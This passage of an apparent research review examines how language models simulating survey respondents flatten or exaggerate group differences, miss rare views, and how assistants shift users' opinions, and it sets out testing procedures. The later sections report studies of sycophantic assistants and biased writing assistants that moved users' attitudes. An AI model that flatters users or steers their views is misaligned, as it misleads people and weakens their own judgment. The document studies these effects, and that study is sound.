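| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
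| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

When given a profile, six of the seven models produced a spread within groups that was 0.485 to 0.749 times the real one. The researchers call these figures variance ratios, but they are ratios of standard deviations, so the models kept only about 24% to 56% of the real variance. Five models exaggerated the gaps between groups. QwQ-32B, the one model that did not reduce the spread within groups, exaggerated the gaps most. GPT-5.1 reduced the spread but did not exaggerate the gaps.

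When the models saw a conversation instead of a profile, the gaps shrank in all seven, but so did the spread within groups in every model except GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues conclude, mainly from another measure, that conversation partly reverses stereotyping. That measure is the share of people whose simulated answers were closer to their group's typical answers than their real answers were. About 50% would be normal, and GPT-5.1's share fell from 81% with a profile to 32% with a conversation. When the researchers used 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group's typical answers.

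But a few turns of conversation about careers evidently made GPT-5.1's answers less typical of the group without making them more accurate. The correlation between its answers and people's own was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information about the person, and 0.57 or 0.54 with a conversation, depending on the topic.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found much larger exaggeration. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, people's demographic details and asked the models questions from the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

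The share explained rises when the gap between groups widens, but also when people within each group become more alike, so a figure like 67% doesn't by itself prove that a model exaggerates the gap. If a model kept the gap between the two car groups as it was but cut the variance within them to a quarter, the share explained by driving would rise from 14% to 40%. But Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps themselves and found them to be two to four times their real size.

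### Gaps that shrink or reverse

Wang, Shan and Ku (November 2026) found the opposite in their audit, *Necessary for What?*. They tested 11 open models on two US surveys, one about economic inequality and the other about national identity and trust in institutions. They gave each model eight of a person's earlier answers, with or without a 15-item demographic profile, and had it predict that person's answers to other questions. They then checked the predictions for about 2,500 gaps between groups, each at least five points wide and clearly present among the real respondents.

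Even when given the person's own profile, the models missed 55% of these gaps. The typical gap in their answers was about a fifth of its real size, and about one in nine of the gaps they did show went in the wrong direction. A simple statistical model given the same information missed only 19%, though it had also learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

The models reproduced differences in people's circumstances much better than differences in their opinions. In the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the gaps in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Among real respondents, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for ensuring adequate retirement incomes, but seven of the 11 models reversed that difference.

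Wang, Shan and Ku also paired each person's earlier answers with somebody else's profile. The median model reproduced 36% of the real gaps in the inequality survey when they grouped its predictions by the profile shown, but 12% when they grouped the same predictions by who the people really were. So a synthetic survey can show a realistic difference between rich and poor because the model has responded to the words "rich" and "poor" while largely ignoring what each person had said. Swapping profiles is an easy way to check any model for this.

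It is unclear why one audit found gaps that were too large and the other found gaps that were too small. The eight earlier answers probably don't explain this, because the models in the later audit reproduced about as many gaps without them. The later audit used the probability a model gave each option, while the earlier one had models write out an answer or a distribution. The audits also used different questions and models. Testers therefore have to measure the gaps for the assistant and topic they are testing.

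The form of the request can also change how a model fails. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked 300 people what objects, ideas and feelings 12 inkblots and abstract artworks brought to mind. These images have no conventional meaning for a group to share. For each of five pairs of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of those groups would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, answering the first as a member of each group. The researchers then tested how well a classifier could identify, from the words alone, which of two groups an answer belonged to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

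| Republicans or Democrats? | Answering for oneself, or as a group member | Predicting what each group would say |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 79% |

(GPT-4o mini was the classifier here. With Llama as the classifier, the accuracies were mostly lower but the pattern was similar.)

Real Republicans and Democrats saw a similarly wide range of things in the inkblots. When GPT-4o mini answered as a member of either party, it correctly showed almost no difference between them, but its answers were far too uniform. When asked what each party would see, it predicted a sharp divide that didn't exist. People also exaggerated the difference, perhaps partly because the researchers had falsely told them that research had found one. Both models are small, and interpreting inkblots is very different from discussing politics. But no developer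 has a policy on how Republicans or Democrats interpret inkblots, so neutrality can't explain the model's uniform answers or the divide it predicted.

### Whether thin prompts are to blame

The prompt "you are a driver" doesn't include enough information to predict which drivers oppose the hypothetical ban. With only that information, even a perfect forecaster would guess yes for every driver. This is a fair objection to judging a model on individual answers when the prompt gives only the person's group. It is a weaker defense of a model whose answers lack variety, because a good forecaster asked for 100 drivers' answers would include about 35 who say no.

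The wording of a persona prompt matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompt formats on five open models. Presenting the persona's details as an interview, or using a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", reduced stereotyping and brought survey answers closer to those of the real group. The models still gave the most uniform self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. A larger model didn't help, since OLMo-2-7B did better than Llama-3.3-70B.

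Giving a model more information about the person it answers for helps less than one might expect. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed a large study of "digital twins", models that answer on behalf of real people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, according to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026). Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question and measured how much of the remaining person-to-person variation GPT-4.1 could predict.

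| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Variation between people that it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Demographic details | 2.2% |
| A full record of earlier surveys | 4.4% |

No model could predict all of the variation in answers, because people change their answers. When participants from the same pool answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation was stable. The full record doubled what the model could predict from demographics but left most of the stable differences unexplained. The records may lack the relevant facts, or the model may fail to use them, but the study can't show which.

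Fine-tuning on people's real answers raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it also made the model worse at predicting who held which view. In the car example, such a model might predict roughly the right number of drivers who oppose the ban but misidentify which drivers they are. Researchers could then use it to estimate how divided drivers are, but not to speak for any individual driver.

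Very detailed invented characters don't solve the problem either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them rate 131 moral scenarios. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same rating for every persona on 17 scenarios. The study has no human ratings of these scenarios, so we don't know how much ideology should explain, but 1,144 people with such different lives would surely not all give the same rating on 17 of them. In the inkblot study, GPT-4o mini's answers remained too alike even when it was given what a person had written about three other images.

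The best evidence against blaming the prompt comes from GPT-3, an old base model. Ahn and colleagues also examined its answers to four attitude questions from a 2016 US election survey. Although the prompts gave only short personal descriptions, the typical spread of GPT-3's answers was 99% of the spread of human answers. Four questions are very few, but the result fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. Better prompts are worth using, but they are unlikely to restore most of the missing disagreement.

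### When nobody sets a persona

Most users never ask an assistant to pretend to be a driver. When it answers in its own voice, it isn't portraying any group, so a uniform answer isn't flattening. None of these studies can show that an assistant's default answers leave out dissenting views, but they do suggest where to look for such omissions in ordinary conversations.

One place to look for disagreement within a group is the answer to a question about that group, such as "What do drivers think of the ban?" In the hypothetical city, an accurate answer would say that most drivers favour some form of ban and about a third oppose any ban. The inkblot results suggest that a model may instead give a caricature of the typical driver. Asking for percentages may help, since models are often better at estimating how opinion divides than at imitating it.

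Balanced answers can also mislead in this way. A reply that drivers fear losing access to the centre while cyclists want cleaner air might seem balanced, but it implies that drivers as a group oppose the ban, when 65% of them favour some form of it. A developer's policy of presenting both sides could encourage this, because describing two opposing groups is an easy way to write a balanced paragraph. Testers should check which people are said to hold each view, as well as which views a reply includes.

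The assistant may also treat a user as a typical member of a group. Zhong and colleagues added statements about a person's values, taken from that person's own survey answers, to the profile as a simulated memory. The share of people whom GPT-5.1 pulled towards their group's typical answers rose from 81% to 93%. The researchers call this result preliminary because they tested only one model and the added statements partly reflect group membership. But it suggests that an assistant with a longer memory won't necessarily treat users more as individuals.

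A tester can check for this with three versions of a request for advice on the car ban: one that says nothing about the user, one that says the user drives to work, and one that says the user drives to work and welcomes the ban. Under a policy of balance, mentioning driving may change the practical details but shouldn't change which positions appear. If the third user gets a reply written for someone who dreads the ban, the assistant has given more weight to the user's group than to what the user said.

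## Finding views that the survey never offered

Suppose 4% of people in the hypothetical city want free public transport instead of any ban on cars. The survey offers only "yes", "yes, with exemptions" and "no", so in a sample of 1,000, the 40 people with this view have to pick one of those answers. Perhaps 24 of them say no, 10 settle for exemptions, and 6 say yes because they also want fewer cars in the centre.

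| Hypothetical sample of 1,000 | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Free public transport instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on record | 500 | 300 | 200 | Not offered |
| Answers people would give if they could | 494 | 290 | 176 | 40 |

An assistant whose answers matched the recorded shares exactly would have a total variation distance of zero from the public, and a reply that set out all three listed positions would have a coverage of 1. But users would still never hear about free public transport. If the survey had offered it as a fourth option, coverage would fall to 0.75, but the distance would rise only to 0.04. Distance measures change little when an assistant omits a rare view, even if the survey asks about it, and no measure can detect the omission of a view that the tester has never heard of.

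### How surveys lose views

Pollsters first have to decide what to ask. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, argued that polls rest on three doubtful assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education and found more than 200 from the years after the student protests of May 1968, but fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools but rarely whether the curriculum or the teaching should change.

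Bourdieu concluded that the questions in a poll depend on the political interests of those who can afford to commission it. The jump in questions about education after 1968 is weak evidence for this, because the public presumably became more interested in education too. The lack of questions about teaching is stronger evidence, since parents and pupils had obvious reasons to care about teaching.

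Benchmarks for AI models that are built from surveys are limited by what pollsters chose to ask. The version of GlobalOpinionQA that *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes has 28,763 question-country pairs, but only 2,088 questions. Adding countries adds answers to the same questions. If neither Pew nor the World Values Survey asked about free public transport, a model could get a perfect score without mentioning it.

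A poll can also ask the right question but leave out an answer. Bourdieu warned that pollsters can't be sure of having foreseen every answer unless they run a preparatory survey. They usually do this with open questions, which people answer in their own words. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of survey research on open questions. Such questions can bring up views that researchers didn't expect, steer people less, and show how people understood the question. But they can produce more refusals and "don't know" answers, and the replies are harder to compare.

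Few researchers who use language models to simulate people have followed this advice. Ma and colleagues checked 53 such studies and found that 11 used open text at all and four relied mainly on it. They recommend open-ended simulation partly as a way to discover the views of groups that surveys struggle to reach. That seems unwise for finding views that a model leaves out, because the model would leave them out of the simulation too. Researchers can use a model to generate views to look for, but they need people to confirm that somebody holds them.

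### What "don't know" can hide

Krell points out in *Silent Identities* that analysts often drop people who don't pick a side. In Bourdieu's example, 20% say yes to a question about the French government, 50% say no and 30% don't reply. Dropping the 30% raises the government's support from 20% to 29%. This doesn't distort the result if the people who didn't reply think like those who did, but Bourdieu found that women gave no answer more often than men, and that the gap widened as questions became more political. In the United States, *Willingness to State an Opinion* found class differences in "don't know" answers, and that people who gave more of them on political questions were less likely to vote.

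In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Adam Berinsky (1999) estimated the views of some people who gave no opinion in a survey. In 1992, interviewers in a US survey asked whether the federal government should see to it that Black and white children went to the same schools. They first asked people whether they had an opinion, and 35.3% didn't offer one. Among those who did, 49.4% supported government action.

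Berinsky fitted two equations together, one predicting who would answer and the other predicting what they would say. People who were more willing to answer than their education, politics and other characteristics predicted also tended to be more supportive than predicted. The correlation between the two unexplained parts was 0.75. Allowing for it lowered estimated support among everyone to 35.9%. If that estimate is right, only about 11% of the people who didn't answer were in favour. Berinsky argues that some opponents kept quiet because they feared they would look racist, whatever their actual reasons for opposing.

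The 1989 election for mayor of New York provided a check on this correction. A poll that ended the day before the vote gave the Black candidate, David Dinkins, 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates. Berinsky's model put Dinkins at 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it. Dinkins won 51.2%. This is strong evidence that undecided voters in that poll leaned towards Dinkins's white opponent, Rudolph Giuliani, though one election can't validate the method for every topic.

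In *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky calls the loss of these people's preferences "exclusion bias" and extends the analysis to social welfare policy and the Vietnam War. His correction estimates how silent people would divide between the listed answers, so it can't reveal an answer that the survey didn't list, such as the free public transport that 4% want.

Other people say "don't know" because they don't know. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys* asked one participant about estate tax twice, the second time without an "I don't know" option, and the participant complained, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing". In its experiments, offering the option mattered mainly for people who knew little about politics and on issues that attract little attention. Forcing everyone to choose can therefore create opinions as well as uncover them. To find out which has happened, a tester has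 to ask people why they hesitated.

### People who are missing or too few

Some people never take the survey. According to the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Amnon Cavari found that Americans who refuse to take part in polls are less educated and less interested in politics than those who agree. *Modern Polling* explains that weighting the sample by age, race or education doesn't necessarily help, because the people who answer may think differently from people of the same age, race and education who don't. Online panels, which many researchers now use, have the same problem, and *Getting the Race Wrong* (2024) found important gaps in which Black voters they reach. In the hypothetical city, a survey could miss the people who may have the best reasons to want free buses, because they work night shifts and may have the least time to fill it in.

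Even if a survey identifies every respondent who holds a rare view, there may be too few of them to analyze in detail. Suppose the pollster identifies all 40 people who want free public transport. The 4% figure is fairly precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. But if half of the 40 say they could accept a ban once buses were free, the margin on that figure is about 15 points. If 20 of the 40 drive, the margin for those drivers is about 22 points. Reducing the margin for the whole group to 5 points would take about 384 people who hold the view, which requires a sample of about 9,600. Most pollsters will reasonably report such a group as "other" or leave it out.

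Researchers studying AI models have hardly begun to look at small groups' views in this way. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only four of those that met their criteria measured how many of people's views a model covers, and all four measured it for a whole population. None compared coverage between countries or looked at the range of views within a subgroup.

### Starting from what people write

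A tester can avoid relying on the pollster's list of answers by collecting views in people's own words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this with about 60 participants per question, which is too few to find most rare views. Online discussions provide far more text.

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues collect opinions from Reddit. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from three communities that discuss economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into claims and groups the claims that express the same opinion. A model then judges which of these opinions appear in another model's replies. On the hypothetical car question, this method could turn up free public transport as an answer even if the tester hadn't thought of it, as long as some commenters had.

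One peer reviewer objected that PluralEval mostly treats an opinion with a few supporters like one with many. That is a fault in a measure of public opinion but an advantage in a search for rare views. A second reviewer objected that the main test counts opinions that appear anywhere in several replies, while a user normally sees only one reply. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what users see.

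*PERSPECTRA* also deals with opinions, but it is less useful for finding new ones. It takes 762 arguments for and against 100 propositions from the debating site Kialo. GPT-4o then rewrote each argument in five ways, using related Reddit comments only as a guide to style, so the comments added no new opinions. Since every argument has to be for or against a proposition, free public transport could appear only as a reason to reject the ban. The benchmark's tasks, such as counting the opinions in a passage, test whether a model can tell views apart, not whether it produces them unprompted.

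In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) studied opinions about books. They took 1,500 Goodreads reviews of each book and grouped similar sentences into "aspects", such as complaints about a slow plot. They then grouped reviews that combined aspects in similar ways into five "perspectives" per book. Five models reviewed the same books with ordinary prompts, with more random sampling, or in the role of varied characters.

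The models' reviews included 41% to 98% of the aspects but only 28% to 52% of the perspectives, depending on the model and prompt. Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 97.6% of the perspectives. For example, when Gemini 2.5 played varied characters, it mentioned 98% of the aspects but only 34% of the perspectives. Similarly, a tester who counted separate arguments about the car ban could mistakenly credit an assistant with variety when it always combined the arguments into the same overall view.

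Majer and colleagues also looked for evidence that such reviews were in models' training data. A web crawl used to train the OLMo models contained an estimated 150,000 Goodreads reviews, and 77 of the study's 100 books appeared in the crawl. This makes it less likely that OLMo's training data lacked varied opinions about books, though the crawl may still have lacked some perspectives on a given book. Because the study used only five broad perspectives per book, it provides little evidence about views as rare as 4%.

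### Measuring the edges of human variety

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured coverage without sorting responses into categories. A program turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually end up close together. Coverage is the share of human responses that have at least one model response within a set radius. That radius is the median distance between a human response and its 15th-nearest human neighbour. A second human sample of the same size shows how much coverage is realistic. The tasks were to think of uses for a rope, list ten unrelated nouns and write a short piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did each task at two temperature settings.

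| Task | Coverage, average of all models | Coverage, best model | Coverage, second human sample | Best model relative to humans, all responses | Best model relative to humans, most unusual 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35.2% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated nouns | 38.6% | 66.6% | 89.4% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Fan fiction | 46.7% | 55.3% | 88.5% | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The second human sample also covered unusual responses less well than typical ones, but the models fell much further behind on them. Taking more samples didn't close this gap. As the number of rope uses rose from 200 to 2,000, the best model went from 52% to 70% of the human level overall but dropped from 51% to 41% on the most unusual responses, evidently because people kept adding odd ideas faster than the model did. Pooling all ten combinations of model and temperature gave ten times as many responses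 as the human sample, but only 79% to 89% of human coverage.

These results concern expression, and they can't show that the models leave out opinions. Yang and colleagues mention free-text surveys only as a possible extension. All five models were post-trained, and the study didn't include their base versions, so it can't show whether post-training caused the gap.

In this framework, whether a response counts as "unusual" depends mainly on how far it lies from other responses, not on how many people hold the view. A common opinion in strange wording could count as unusual. "Make the buses free and leave the cars alone" might count as typical even if only 4% of people agree with it, because its wording resembles that of many other comments about traffic.

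### How rare views get lost again

Free text can include views that a survey's answer options leave out, but a tester can lose rare views again while collecting and sorting it. A reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the site. Selecting comments by votes can narrow the range of views further. PERSPECTRA took at most 100 comments from each thread, starting with the highest-scoring. This is a sensible way to avoid junk, but in a long thread it also removes sincere opinions that other users disliked.

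Clustering programs often have a category for text that doesn't fit any cluster. Majer and colleagues excluded such sentences from their aspects, which is reasonable when the aim is to find recurring opinions. Someone looking for rare opinions should read these excluded sentences first.

Mundada and colleagues compared their model judge with people on 100 pairs of a reply and an opinion, and it agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its errors were lenient: it accepted replies that were on the right topic but made a subtly different point. They argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, since the judge is lenient towards all of them. That would follow only if every model produced such replies equally often. A lenient judge is also likely to overstate coverage of rare views that resemble popular ones. If a reply suggests free buses alongside a car ban, the judge might count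 it as expressing the view that the city should have free buses instead of a ban.

Measures based on distance between texts have the same weakness. Majer and colleagues found a sentence clustered with others of the opposite sentiment because they were all about the same thing. Yang and colleagues had people and models check the fan fiction matches, and these raters judged 52% of the covered passages clearly similar in theme to the nearest model passage, but only 32% similar in events.

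A rare comment may also be a joke. If one person jokingly proposes replacing cars with horses, a tester who adds this to the list will penalise assistants for leaving out something that nobody wants. But discarding every odd comment would repeat the pollster's mistake of leaving out views that people do hold. Rarity alone doesn't show whether a comment is sincere, so the tester needs to ask the person who wrote it.

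A reply doesn't have to include every sincere view. Under the fair-representation rule that Stray and colleagues suggest, a group that makes up 4% of people would be guaranteed a place only in a reply with room for at least 25 positions. An assistant can reasonably leave free public transport out of a short answer about whether to ban cars. Leaving it out is harder to justify when a user asks what the city could do instead of banning cars. A tester should ask both questions, because the second can draw out rare views without naming them.

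### Building a reference set that includes rare views

The following procedure produces a list of views against which a tester can score an assistant.

1. Decide whose views count before collecting any. Residents of the hypothetical city and people who drive in from outside may want different things.
2. Start with an open question that doesn't assume a ban, such as "What, if anything, should the city do about traffic in the centre?" Show people the listed options only afterwards.
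3. Ask enough people. If a share p of the population holds a view and a share m of those people would mention it unprompted, a random sample of about 3 / (p × m) has a 95% chance of including at least one mention. For a view that 4% hold and half of them would mention, that is 150 people. Hearing it from at least three people takes about 315.
4. When people say "don't know", ask what makes the question hard to answer. Let them reply in writing and in private, since some may not want to tell an interviewer.
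5. Look for people whom surveys miss, for instance through employers with night shifts, tenants' groups and religious congregations. Search public consultations and online forums as well. These sources can add views to the list, but they can't show how common a view is.
6. Have two people sort the answers separately and read everything that fits no group. A model can suggest groups, but it shouldn't decide what to discard.
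7. Write each view as a sentence that separates it from its nearest neighbour: "The city should make public transport free instead of banning cars." Show the sentence to the people who proposed it, and ask whether it is what they meant and whether they really want it. Keep the view if several people say yes, however odd it sounds.
8. Run a new survey with the added options, plus "something else" and "don't know", to estimate how many people hold each view. Give the margins of error, and mark views that are too rare to measure as "share unknown".
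9. Put the open question to a second group of people and count how many of the listed views they mention. If 150 new people mention only 80% of the list between them, an assistant that covers 75% in 150 replies is doing nearly as well as they did.
10. Score common and rare views separately, and have people who hold the rare ones check the matches. For each view that the assistant leaves out, test whether it can recognise the view and argue for it on request. If a base version is available, check whether that model volunteers the view more often.

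## Measuring what neutral and narrow answers do to users

A tester who wants to know how an assistant's replies affect users' opinions has to run experiments on people, because scoring the replies can't show this. An assistant could leave free public transport out of every reply without changing what anyone in the hypothetical city thinks about buses, or it could mention every view and still persuade half its users to support the car ban.

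Such experiments should measure four outcomes separately: whether users change their opinions, whether their opinions become more alike, whether people with minority views stay willing to express them, and how much users trust the assistant. Suppose supporters of the hypothetical ban rate it 80 out of 100 on average, and an equal number of opponents rate it 20. After using a one-sided assistant, supporters rate the ban 84 and opponents rate it 32. After using a balanced assistant, they rate the ban 76 and 24. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 52 in both cases, but only the one-sided assistant moves the overall average, from 50 to 58. A third assistant might leave every rating unchanged and still make opponents less willing to speak at a public meeting.

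### When the assistant takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in people's posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

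A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it happened even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference.

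Warnings seem to work better in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which researchers had instructed to change their minds. It was less persuasive when people had been warned that its training data favoured the other party. Warnings may work better there because a chatbot's argument is easy to recognise as an argument, while a suggested phrase appears when people are still working out what to say. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant searched their own memories less for ideas and spent more effort judging and developing the ideas on the screen. A resident who intends to write about deliveries might write about clean air instead because the assistant suggested it first.

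People can also become more or less sure of an opinion without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of change in 304 Americans. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read an AI-written comment for or against it, and rated it again. On matters of opinion, the comment matched the participant's initial side half the time, by design. Afterwards, participants were on the comment's side 65% of the time. Their ratings moved towards the comment's position by an average of 10.9 points, compared with 15.4 points for factual claims.

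Comments in a plain tone, with neither hedging nor claims of certainty, shifted people's views most. The model wrote this way by default, so an assistant can be persuasive without sounding like a campaigner. But in 19% of all trials, people moved away from the AI's position, in some cases because they had misread which side it was on.

These experiments measured attitudes minutes after people had read or used the AI's text, so they can't show whether the changes last. In Wu and colleagues' study, every comment on an opinion also took a side, and the slider couldn't rest at 50. The study therefore can't show what effect a balanced comment would have had.

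### Trust is a poor guide to influence

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 model that argued for or against it. When the model shared their opinion, people trusted it more and found it more competent, warmer and more persuasive. The correlation between a person's support for the proposal and their trust in the model was 0.29 when the model argued for it and −0.24 when it argued against. Yet people changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Asking users how persuasive an assistant is would therefore give a misleading picture of how much it changes their opinions.

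It is unclear how much of that change was persuasion, because every participant talked to a model about the topic. People whose first answer is unusually extreme tend to give a milder one the second time, which can look like persuasion by a model that disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues rule out another explanation, that people who agreed with the model had no room to move further, since only 3% were already at the end of the scale.

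Because users prefer answers that agree with them, companies that train assistants on users' satisfaction have a reason to abandon neutrality. Staying neutral may lose them only a little approval, since people in Stray and colleagues' study approved of balanced replies almost as much as of replies that argued only their own side.

### Whether users become more alike

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that an assistant that tells users what they want to hear brings their decisions closer together, contrary to what one might expect. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

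The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but still didn't make the gap significantly wider than it was without AI.

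Convergence of this kind isn't evidence of erasure. On decisions with a correct answer, the assistant made people more accurate, so they were right to converge. The gap narrowed about as much on decisions that depend on personal preferences, where convergence is harder to judge. It narrowed more when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing arguments, so people may have learned of some they hadn't considered. If the same holds for political questions, a good balanced answer would also make users' views somewhat more alike.

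A tester therefore needs to know who changed their views as well as by how much. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants in grids of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Grids that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones, though the researchers call the finding preliminary. Less polarisation could mean that both sides found common ground or that the smaller side gave in. Counting how many people still hold each view at the end would help distinguish the two.

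An AI's effect on a group may also not show up in data on individuals. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed politics in small groups while an AI suggested messages. How often a person used the suggestions was not significantly related to how the variety of opinions around them changed. The researchers point out that this would be expected if the AI affected the network as a whole. Experiments on convergence should therefore randomise whole groups, not only individuals.

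### What drives a simulation of collective opinion

It is hard to run an experiment on a whole society, so some researchers simulate a society instead. Before running their simulation in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve or draft social media posts without changing the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. When it improved posts, Gemma 3 12B moved them in favour of every topic tested except atheism.

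The researchers then added these shifts to a simulation of a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users. In each round, every user's opinion becomes

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion that the user's contacts appear to hold

where λ is the user's stubbornness. The AI changes only how opinions appear to others. With 60% of users letting it edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times as much as the edits alone would have shifted it.

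That multiplier depends heavily on λ, which the researchers chose. They also solved a simpler version, in which everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post and influence between contacts balances out. If m is the share of the original opinion that survives an edit, then

amplification = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With m at 0.8, the network multiplies the AI's bias by 3.2 if λ is 0.1, by 1.6 if λ is 0.3, and by 0.6 if λ is 0.6. The network cannot amplify the bias if people give at least half the weight to their original opinions. The main simulation also assumes that the same people always use the AI, that its slant never changes, and that users average their contacts' opinions and never argue or fall silent. The result is a good reason to measure how stubborn people are, but it doesn't predict what will happen on any real network.

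Under the same equations, an editor with no preference for either side could still shift opinion. If the hypothetical car answers are scored as 1 for yes, 0.5 for exemptions and 0 for no, the public average is 0.65. An AI that tones down every post by moving it a fifth of the way towards 0.5 would lower this average by 0.03 at first and, if λ is 0.3, by about 0.05 in the long run. Public opinion drifts towards the smaller side because toning down every post weakens the larger side more overall.

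*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports another simulation, in which neutral models influenced groups less than models that agreed or disagreed with users. The neutral models had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, perhaps because a neutral reply brought in a perspective the group lacked. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

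### The spiral of silence

Neutral answers could affect people with minority views in two opposite ways. They could protect these people, because the assistant doesn't push them towards the majority and may show that others take their view seriously. They could also make it seem that nobody shares their view, if the reply leaves that view out or the assistant refuses to discuss the subject.

The second expectation relies on the spiral of silence, a theory that the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. She argued that people fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining support. Those who think they are in the majority speak up, while those who think they are in the minority keep quiet. Their silence makes their view look even rarer, which silences more people.

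An assistant could start such a spiral only if leaving out a view makes people think fewer others hold it. Zerback and Fawzi (2016) provide some indirect evidence for this in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, which found that a fairly small number of online opinions considerably changed how much public support people thought there was for evicting violent immigrants. But reading comments that favour one side is different from reading a reply that leaves out a third side. An assistant's omission could have a weaker effect, because users may not notice that anything is missing, or a stronger one, because they may take the reply as a summary of what everybody thinks.

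There is much more evidence for the next step in the theory, that people who feel outnumbered keep quiet, but the effect is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. Perceived support therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness. The correlation was no weaker online, and it reached 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives, which could well include a car ban.

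Anonymity doesn't remove the effect either. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users and found that they were less likely to share a view they thought was in the minority. They were more willing to share minority views in communities they saw as diverse, which somewhat supports the idea that a reply with several positions could protect people from this effect. But these are correlations, and people who enjoy arguing may both speak up more and notice more disagreement.

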